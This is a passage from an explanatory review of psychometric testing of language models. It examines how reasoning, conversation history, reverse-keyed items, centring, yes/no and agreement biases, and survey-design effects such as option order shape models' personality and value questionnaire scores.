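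Madur also measured how well the five models agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Over all the scenarios, it was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. On 21 scenarios where at least one model had disagreed with the others in instant mode, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The 95% interval for this increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

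Even a clearer increase in agreement would be hard to attribute to thinking, because Madur selected the 21 scenarios on which the models had not fully agreed in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was chance, so agreement on these scenarios would tend to rise in any second round, including another instant one. The models had agreed completely on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only stay the same or fall, and it fell to 0.95. A second set of instant answers would show how much of the change in either group comes from thinking.

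Like the score in *AuAu*, a yes-or-no verdict also misses any change in how strongly a model agrees, which would move a questionnaire score.

### Do the answers become less consistent?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (March 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied how much models' answers varied. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, both with five-point scales. They asked the questions one after another in a single chat, in a new random order for each run. Each model completed 250 runs (70 for the Claude models) at temperature 0.6.

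In the reasoning experiment, the researchers ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3 and Claude with reasoning on and off. For DeepSeek, they compared V3 with R1, so they could not rule out an effect of R1's training. The standard deviation of the answers to each question across runs increased with reasoning effort in GPT-OSS. For the other models pooled together, it was higher with reasoning than without.

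At the same time, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 became more certain of each answer when they reasoned first, while DeepSeek's certainty did not change significantly. Tosato and colleagues measured certainty with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the answer the model gave, so it falls to 1 when the model is certain. They call the combination paradoxical and suggest that a model writes different justifications in different runs, which lead it to different answers.

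The formula for the spread supports this account. Perplexity reflects only the first term, the uncertainty left in the answer after the model has written its reasoning, and ignores the second, the differences between explanations. In the invented example above, reasoning lowers the average perplexity from 3 (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10) to 1, although the standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.71. First-token probabilities read after a single explanation have the same weakness, because they can be nearly certain for an answer that the next explanation would reverse.

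Question order is another possible cause. The order changed in every run, so part of the spread is a reaction to it, and reasoning may have strengthened that reaction. Repeating the same order many times would separate the effect of order from the effect of different explanations. The reported results concern spread, so the averages over 250 runs may be almost the same with and without reasoning.

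Madur's models seem much steadier, but the study's design probably accounts for much of this. Each scenario was a separate call, so their order could not affect the verdicts. Three of the five models ran at temperature 0, and only a complete reversal of the verdict counted as a change.

### Do earlier answers help?

In a chat, a model's earlier answers affect its next rating much as an explanation does, because the model wrote both. Tosato and colleagues therefore also compared answers with and without the conversation history, rewording the questions between runs and setting the temperature to 0. With the history, answers became more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and more consistent in four larger models.

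Sandhan and colleagues found that including the conversation history mostly made answers more consistent. They ran a personality questionnaire three times at different temperatures. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 41% of the questions when each was asked separately, and on 72% when the history was included.

In their experiment, the questions came in the same order every time, so the history was similar in every run and pushed the model towards similar answers. When the wording differs between runs, a small change can flip an early answer, which stays in the chat and can influence all later answers. Sandhan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they paraphrased the questions, the history no longer made GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B more consistent. With history, the larger Llama models were also clearly more consistent than the 8B version, which agrees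 with the difference between small and large models that Tosato and colleagues report.

### Closer to people, or only more varied?

Libovický asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 WVS questions in one conversation. The prompt asked either for a number alone or for a step-by-step justification followed by the number. The models answered with greedy decoding or with sampling at temperature 0.7. Libovický then rescaled the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and calculated the average squared difference from the answers of American respondents, so a lower number means a closer match:

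| Model | Number only, greedy | Reasoning, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and the United Kingdom is 0.009, and the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069. With sampling, reasoning brought three models closer to the American answers but moved EuroLLM much further away. With greedy decoding, reasoning doubled Mistral's distance from the American answers and more than doubled Qwen's. A study of Mistral could therefore conclude that reasoning makes its values more American or less American, depending on the decoding method.

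One likely reason is that greedy decoding produces a single explanation per question, which determines the model's answer, while sampling averages over many explanations. When explanations lead to different ratings, as in the invented example, the greedy answer can be far from that average.

Libovický also found that Llama 3's results stabilized with fewer samples when it reasoned, and suggests that reasoning reduces the variation between samples. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tosato and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Libovický averaged over 143 questions, and such an average can be steady even if the answers to single questions vary. Libovický also prompted an ordinary model to explain itself, whereas Tosato and colleagues used models trained to reason.

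Another result in the same study suggests that reasoning made the answers more varied. Libovický also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give. With sampling, reasoning lowered the divergence from 2.99 to 1.47 for Llama 3 and from 0.77 to 0.26 for Mistral. Spreading answers over more options would lower it, although an average closer to the human one could also contribute.

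Of the setups in the table, Mistral with reasoning and sampling came closest to human answers on single questions, but the correlations between its answers were less human-like than when it gave only numbers. Libovický treated each run as a person, calculated how strongly the answers to different questions correlated, and compared the pattern with the one among Americans. The distance was 1.62 with reasoning and sampling and 1.17 with only numbers, while distances between human populations range from 0.64 to 0.95. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral's answers were too predictable from one another, as if each run applied one outlook to every question.

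## Do the scores reflect values or a habit of answering towards one end of the scale?

A high rating on a tradition item can mean that a model gives tradition priority, or that it tends to give high ratings whatever the item says. Questionnaire designers use reverse-keyed items to tell these possibilities apart. For example, someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". If a respondent agrees with both, the content of the statements can't explain the answers.

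In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate 50 personality statements from 1 to 5. They flipped the ratings of reverse-keyed statements, where a high rating means less of the trait (a 2 became a 4), and subtracted the average of these flipped ratings from the average of the others. This difference, which they call agree bias, is 0 for a respondent who reacts only to content and 4 for one who always answers 5. It averaged close to 0 among about a million people who took the test online, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which was not statistically significant.

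### Separating the trait from the bias

Three models are too few to show how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 and started from a formula for a single answer:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rating that respondent $i$ gives to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level on the trait. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ shifts all of a respondent's ratings in the same direction, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 gives average ratings of 4.5 on ordinary items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones.

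With enough items the noise averages out, and the respondent's two averages are

$$\bar{R}_{f,i} = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \bar{R}_{r,i} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

for ordinary (forward-keyed) and reverse-keyed items. The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign. If the trait and the bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is therefore $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each average has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so their correlation is

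$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between respondents' averages on ordinary and reverse-keyed items is −1 if they differ only in the trait, because those who score high on one set score low on the other. It is +1 if they differ only in bias, because bias moves both averages in the same direction. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is $(1+\rho)/2$.

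The same equations give estimates for one respondent. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on ordinary agreeableness items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model would score 4.2 on a questionnaire made only of the ordinary items and 2.6, after flipping, on one made only of the reverse-keyed items. The gap of 1.6 between these scores is twice the bias. Sühr and colleagues call this gap agree bias, so their values of 0.6 and 1.5 correspond to a $b$ of 0.3 and 0.75.

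### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. The table shows the correlation between the averages for ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

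| Trait | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The middle column leaves out five models that answered all 300 items with the same number. Two of them have only about a billion parameters, but one has 30 billion.

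These shares depend on how much the models differ in the trait as well as in the bias. If developers train their models towards the same agreeable personality, the trait will vary little between models, and even a modest bias will explain most of the remaining variation. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the trait and 0.3 for the bias, the bias share is 90%. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2, the share is 10%, although the bias's standard deviation is only a third smaller. The shares therefore don't measure how much of one model's answer is habit. But the models' trait estimates lay near the middle of the scale on all five traits, so the analysis found little sign that the models shared a strong personality.

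Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

The bias pushed some models towards agreement and others towards disagreement, whereas all three models that Sühr and colleagues tested in 2023 leaned towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues conclude that training a model to please users is an unlikely cause, since it should push every model towards "yes". A preference for flattering answers would not explain the bias either, because a model that favours agreeable-sounding answers would agree with the ordinary items and reject the reverse-keyed ones, which would raise the trait estimate without changing the bias estimate. This analysis would therefore count the flattering shift that Salecha and colleagues measured as part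 of the trait, so removing response bias does not guarantee an accurate profile.

### What happens without reverse-keyed items?

Meyer and colleagues also ran 24 scales and tasks on willingness to take risks, for a total of 29 instruments. The proportion of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half. The higher this proportion was, the less consistent the models' answers looked. Its correlation with the average correlation between items was −0.95 in the models, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

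This follows from the formula for a single answer. Two ordinary items have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so bias raises alpha just as a real trait would. After the ratings of reverse-keyed items are flipped, an ordinary and a reverse-keyed item have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$, so bias lowers the consistency between them.

All of this evidence concerns personality and risk, and Meyer and colleagues say that other domains remain to be tested. The argument matters for values because neither the PVQ nor the MFQ has reverse-keyed items. The scoring keys in *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024), for the MFQ-30, and *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), for the MFQ-2, average the ratings without reversing any. The MFQ-30 includes two unscored items to catch careless respondents. Nearly everyone should agree that "It is better to do good than to do bad", and hardly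 anyone should say that being good at maths is relevant to judging right and wrong. A model that rates both highly has a habit of answering high, but two items are too few to measure that habit.

A habit of giving high numbers would shift answers to different WVS questions in different directions. It would make religion seem less important to the model, because 1 means "Very important" on that item, but it would make actions such as divorce seem more justifiable.

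If the average correlation of 0.61 carried over to the PVQ-RR, a value with three items would have an alpha of 3 × 0.61 / (1 + 2 × 0.61) = 0.82 across models, even if the models had no priorities. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that the questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of the groups. That is good evidence about people, whose answers mostly follow content in the personality data, but it doesn't show that the same alphas in models would reflect values.

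### What centring removes

Centring can do part of the work of reverse-keyed items. If no item on a value questionnaire is reverse-keyed and the noise averages out, respondent $i$'s score on value $v$ is $\theta_{iv} + b_i$. The respondent's average over all values is $\bar{\theta}_i + b_i$. Subtracting it gives

$$(\theta_{iv} + b_i) - (\bar{\theta}_i + b_i) = \theta_{iv} - \bar{\theta}_i$$

and the bias disappears. So does $\bar{\theta}_i$, the average importance the respondent gives to values in general. Without reverse-keyed items, a model that cares strongly about everything and a model that likes high numbers produce the same ratings, and centring treats them alike.

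This works only if the bias is equal on all items. If it differs from value to value, the centred score is

$$(\theta_{iv} - \bar{\theta}_i) + (b_{iv} - \bar{b}_i)$$

so centring removes only the average bias. In the invented example below, a model's true ratings on the six-point PVQ scale are 5, 4, 3 and 2. The centred scores are in brackets.

| Value | No bias | +1 on every value | +2 on every value | +1.5 on tradition only | Always answers 4 |
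|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 (+1.5) | 6 (+1.5) | 6 (+0.75) | 5 (+1.13) | 4 (0) |
| Self-direction | 4 (+0.5) | 5 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.75) | 4 (+0.13) | 4 (0) |
| Tradition | 3 (−0.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 5 (−0.25) | 4.5 (+0.63) | 4 (0) |
| Power | 2 (−1.5) | 3 (−1.5) | 4 (−1.25) | 2 (−1.88) | 4 (0) |

As in the earlier example, centring removes a uniform shift unless the shift would push a rating past the top of the scale. A bias of 2 does this, so benevolence ties with self-direction. When the bias affects only tradition, tradition overtakes self-direction, and centring does not restore the order. If the model always answers 4, every centred score is 0, as it would be for a model that gives all values equal priority. Standardising the ratings, as Haslett and colleagues did, is impossible here because it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

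### Is there a preference for "no"?

Experiments with yes-or-no questions show whether the bias varies from item to item. As in reverse keying, the researcher asks about the same content in opposite wordings.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but concludes that in English, models lean towards answering "no", whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement.

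Braun's counts support a different reading. A model that answers based on content should say "yes" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree that this is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this is valid?", so half of its replies across both questions should be "yes". The table uses his counts for the 3,394 English texts.

| Model | "Yes" when asked if it agrees | "Yes" when asked if it disagrees | Share of "yes" over both |
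|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, and the fifth, GPT-4o, was almost balanced. Braun reached the opposite conclusion because he compared the number of "no" replies to the disagreement question with the number of times the model chose the second label in the neutral wording, although "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first label. This error doesn't affect his other result, that in English, models rejected the statement more often when asked a plain yes-or-no question than when offered two labels. But the neutral wording always listed the affirmative label first, so a tendency to choose the first option could have produced the difference.

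### Order, word or verdict?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models shift towards "no" on moral dilemmas and that people do not. In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, first released in July 2026, Huang examines what this shift consists of. When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", a model could be drawn to "no" because it is the last option, because of the word itself, or because it rejects the proposed action.

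He put twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them from the earlier study, to Claude, GPT and Gemini models. He asked both whether the model approved of the action and whether it opposed it. Half of the prompts listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. In a further set, he replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels. His measure of bias is 0 when these changes make no difference and negative when they push answers towards "no".

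The bias was −0.32 for Claude Sonnet, with −0.18 from the order of the options and −0.14 from the word "no". For Claude Haiku it was −0.86, with −0.33 from order and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had biases within 0.04 of zero. Extended reasoning reduced the bias in both Claude models. When the options had arbitrary labels, no leading model in this first set noticeably tended to reject the action itself.

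A later, larger version of the study qualifies this result. In that version, GPT-5.6 Luna's total bias was only about −0.08 at all three reasoning settings, but its bias towards one verdict, whatever the label, was 0.42 at the lowest setting and 0.22 at the highest. Other biases in the opposite direction hid this in the total. Huang found that such verdict biases were largest in some of the newest models, so balancing the order and the verb is not enough to rule them out.

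The size of the bias also depended on the dilemma. Huang describes the probability of endorsing an action under two opposite wordings as

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance on the dilemma from −1 to +1, $m$ is the push from the wording, and $s$ is small for a model that answers decisively. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model has no lean ($\theta = 0$), the two wordings give 73% and 27%. On one where it leans strongly ($\theta = 0.8$), they give 99% and 95%. The same push moves the answer by 46 points in one case and 4 in the other.

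Changing the layout of the answer scale also has the most effect when a model is nearly tied between answers. If bias affects PVQ ratings in the same way, centring will remove only part of it from the profile, but no study has tested this.

### The same judgement in six languages

In October 2026, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended the method to English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Eight models judged up to 105 short stories, most of them written to illustrate violations of moral foundations, and produced 1.1 million replies. Every question appeared in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the same question with "right". If $q_p$ is the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and $q_{np}$ the share when it says "right", the judgement and the bias are

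$$s = \frac{q_p + q_{np}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_p - q_{np}}{2}$$

Suppose a model calls an act wrong in 60% of replies to the first wording and 82% of replies to the second. Then $s$ is 0.71 and $b$ is −0.11, the average $b$ that Huang and colleagues found. A negative $b$ means a preference for "no", and $b$ was negative for all 48 combinations of model and language. The table gives averages over the six languages. The last two columns come from prompts in which the model chose between two complete statements, each labelled with a letter.

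| Model | Preference for "yes" over "no" | Preference for the statement listed second | Preference for the statement that repeats the question's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| GPT-6 luna | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
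| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.20 |

The preference for "no" was larger for stories about acceptable acts than for clear violations, so here too the bias varied with the item. Some of this preference may be sincere, because an act such as eating soup with a fork is neither right nor wrong, and someone could reasonably answer "no" to both questions. Opposite wordings separate bias from sincere answers only if rejecting one wording means accepting the other.

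Negative questions caused more trouble because both "yes" and "no" can introduce the same opinion after a question like "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" Huang and colleagues found that judgement profiles based on the opening word of these replies correlated at only 0.67 with profiles based on the rest of the sentence. The full sentences correlated at 0.94 with answers in free prose. Researchers who write reverse-keyed value items should therefore avoid making them by adding "not". Negation doesn't explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, though, because leaving out reverse-keyed items with a negation changed their correlations by at most 0.08.

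### How much content survives?

The ten proprietary models in Meyer and colleagues' study were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Across the 14 instruments that had both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person. Proprietary models' averages on the two kinds of item were still positively correlated, but more weakly. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, and the figure for the average person is low partly because individual habits cancel out when thousands of people are averaged.

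The moral dilemmas give stronger evidence that models respond to a question's content rather than favouring one end of the scale. Huang and colleagues asked for graded ratings instead of a verdict, and varied the scale, its direction, the wording, and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. Across these versions, the leading models' ratings on an axis from −1 to +1 had a spread of only 0.12 to 0.21. Two other models classified the leading models' free-text answers, which correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. Huang and colleagues also removed the judgements that all models shared and compared the profiles that remained. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with 5 expected by chance. With free-prose answers, the number fell to 15.

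Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports that models answered consistently on a questionnaire about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing borderline requests. About half the rating items were reverse-keyed. The items formed five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. But Contreras chose the items and their scoring direction partly from how the answers varied together, so bias could have helped to form a group. A single bias shared by all items could hardly explain all five groups, because self-reported caution was almost unrelated to the other four. The answers were a poor guide to behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of what the same models wrote.

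The strongest evidence that value profiles reflect the content of the items comes from differences between one model's scores on different values. A uniform habit of answering towards one end of the scale cannot explain why GPT-4o mini rated universalism at the top and power at the bottom in all five presentations that Hyland and colleagues tried. That ranking must come from the items, though it may reflect what the model has learned about agreeable answers. Meyer and colleagues' finding casts more doubt on claims that one model values tradition more than another, especially when they rely on raw scores.

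An easy test that nobody has yet tried is to reverse the answer scale on half the items of a questionnaire. On the PVQ-RR, 1 would mean "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for others. A tendency to choose high numbers would then raise some scores and lower others, and the difference would show how strong the tendency is. The test would miss a tendency to choose the words "like me", because a model could still choose them whichever number they were attached to.

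## Do language models react to questionnaire design as people do?

People also change their answers when a questionnaire's wording or layout changes. Survey researchers usually study this with split-ballot experiments, in which two similar groups answer different versions of the same question. If the groups are large enough, a difference between their answers comes from the version. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a 1982 review by Kalton and Schuman, covers research on the tendency to agree with statements, "don't know" answers, middle options and option order. If language models changed their answers in the same ways, their sensitivity to prompts would be less of an objection to testing them with questionnaires.

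### Six effects in people

Some people agree with almost any statement, a tendency known as acquiescence. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect. People may agree out of politeness, because disagreeing can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire, or because agreeing takes less effort than looking for objections. Neither explanation applies directly to a text predictor, which uses the same amount of computation for "yes" as for "no" when it answers without reasoning. A model could still learn to agree from its training text or from training to please users, although Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards disagreement.

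People also treat "forbid" and "not allow" differently. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook figure, describes a study that Rugg published in 1941. Some respondents were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Far more people answered "no" to the first question than "yes" to the second, although both answers favor banning the speeches. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. The same could be true for a language model, since it learns the associations of words from text.

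The order of the options matters most when a list is long and several options seem equally good. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, tested this with a question about values. In the 1984 General Social Survey, American adults saw a card listing 13 qualities of a child and chose the three most desirable. The analysis included 905 respondents who saw the standard order and 446 who saw the reverse. The table shows some of the results.

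| Quality | Place in the standard list | Chosen, standard order | Place in the reversed list | Chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Krosnick and Alwin explain the advantage of early options by how much effort people put into answering. Many people stop at the first acceptable answers, and the early options also get more thought and set the standard for the rest. As this account predicts, the effect was strongest among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary. On the same account, the last options should have the advantage when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because people have the most time to think about those. A model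 has the whole list in its prompt and does not get tired, so this explanation is no reason to expect it to favour early options. Any preference for a position must come from what it learned in training.

If a scale has no middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the mild answers on either side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in survey experiments that when a scale with a middle option gains a "don't know", some people without a view move from the middle to "don't know". Both effects make sense for people with weak or no opinions, and a nearly undecided model could react similarly.

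In a Gallup poll of September 1997, half of the respondents judged first whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. The others answered in the opposite order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

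People may have judged the second politician against the first, or they may have wanted their two answers to be consistent. A model that answers the questions in one chat or battery could show a similar effect.

### Nine models and 2,578 question pairs

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested five of these effects, but not question order. It used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the chat version of each, Solar (an instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 2), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. All date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The study excluded GPT-4 because it seldom gave a valid answer.

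The researchers started from Pew opinion questions and wrote a changed version of each. For example, one question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the changed version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". They made 739 such pairs to test the five effects. Another 1,839 pairs tested three changes that people supposedly ignore: a wrong letter in some words, two swapped letters inside a word, and a word with all its inner letters scrambled.

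Each model answered both versions of every question 50 times at temperature 1. For acquiescence, the score for one pair was the change in the share of answers that chose the asserted option:

$$\Delta = \text{share of "yes" in the changed version} - \text{share of the same opinion in the original}$$

If a model answered "more united" in 20 of 50 runs and "yes" in 27 of 50, $\Delta$ would be 54% − 40% = 14 points. For "forbid", the score was the share of answers that would not allow something minus the share that would forbid it. The other scores were also meant to be positive when a model shifted as people do. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged $\Delta$ over all pairs for each effect and tested whether the average differed from zero.

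The table gives the averages in percentage points from the 2023 preprint by Tjuatja and colleagues. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Model | Agreeing | "Forbid" | Option order | Middle option removed | "Don't know" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9* | −60.4* | 24.9* | 1.1 | 4.3* |
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9* | −55.1* | 45.8* | −3.5* | 4.1* |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.3* | −42.2* | 5.1* | 12.2* | 2.4* |
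| Llama 2 7B chat | 1.1 | −7.1 | −9.8* | 20.1* | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 1.9 | −7.3 | −9.3* | 21.3* | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 11.1* | 4.0 | −0.5 | 26.5* | 1.6* |
| Solar | 18.5* | 6.8 | −9.7* | 17.5* | 1.9* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5* | 25.3* | −2.7 | 25.0* | −11.9* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.5* | 8.6 | −11.1* | 2.0 | 0.1 |

No model matched people on all five effects. Tjuatja and colleagues consider Llama 2 70B the most human-like because its answers shifted significantly in the same direction as people's on four of them, but on "forbid" its answers shifted strongly in the opposite direction.

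The option-order column may have the wrong sign. The printed formula takes the share of answers for the last option in the reversed list and subtracts the share for the first option in the original list. These are the same option, so a positive score means that it was chosen more often at the bottom of the list than at the top. But the paper describes people as favouring the top. The signs should be reversed, unless the letters in the formula refer to a recoding step that the paper doesn't explain. With the signs reversed, Solar would match people on four effects and Llama 2 70B on three, but still no model would match on all five.

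The large negative scores for "forbid" are probably weak evidence of how models react to the word itself. Both versions of these questions offered "A. Yes" and "B. No". A model that always answered A would allow everything in the original version and forbid everything in the changed one, for a score of −100. The three untuned Llama models scored between −42 and −60, so a tendency to answer "A" or "yes" could explain most of the result. There were also only 40 such pairs, and in some the two questions are not equivalent. In one pair printed in the preprint, the original question is whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, and the changed version is whether companies should be forbidden to track their employees' attendance with it.

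All nine models also reacted to the supposedly harmless changes. In Llama 2 7B chat, the preprint reports that "wouldn't you agree" raised agreement by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, whereas scrambling the inner letters of words changed the share of that answer by 12.0 points. The published version identifies 27 settings where a harmless change significantly affected both a chat model and its untuned counterpart. The effect was larger in the chat model in 21 of them, and 68% larger on average. The chat models reacted less than the untuned ones to most of the changes that do affect people, particularly wording changes.

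Scrambled letters are harder for a model than for a person, because people recognise "pvarite" as "private" while a model receives an unfamiliar string of tokens. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier studies of reading for the claim that people would ignore these changes. They did not give any of the changed questions to people, so their results can show whether a model's answers moved in the expected direction but not whether they moved as far as people's would.

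People who are sure of their opinions react less to changes of wording, but in the same study the models showed no consistent link between certainty and the size of the shift. This is evidence against the idea that a change in the prompt mainly affects answers on which a model is undecided. One possible reason is that a model can be certain of an answer label, such as "A", without being certain of an opinion, so its answer can still change when that label is attached to a different option.

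### Agreement in newer models

Braun returned to acquiescence in 2025 with 37,975 question variants and newer models. He objected to the phrase "wouldn't you agree" because a "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous and the negative affects people's answers. His own questions therefore included a plain "Do you agree", which he compared with a neutral choice between two labels. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of agreeing answers between the two, calculated from his counts. If the human estimate of about 10% applied, the numbers would be near +10.

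| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19 | −48 | +28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −38 | −58 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −13 | +26 | −18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14 | +25 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | −21 | +14 | +13 |

All five models agreed less in English. Braun describes this as a bias towards "no", but a preference for the first-listed option could also explain it. Four of the five models also said "yes" too often when the "agree" and "disagree" questions are taken together. The German and Polish results have no common direction. The German results come from only 755 contract clauses, and because each language has a single source of texts, it is hard to separate the effect of language from that of subject.

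The counts also support his objection to negative questions. Replacing "Do you agree" with "Don't you agree" raised the share of "yes" in English by 4 to 8 points in every model. The positive scores in the first column of the Tjuatja table may therefore come partly from the leading phrase.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also found no common direction among its 29 models, as some leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. Only 9 models scored above chance. These were logic questions with right answers, so the result shows that models can favour one answer but not how strongly they would do so on value items.

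### Testing the order of questions

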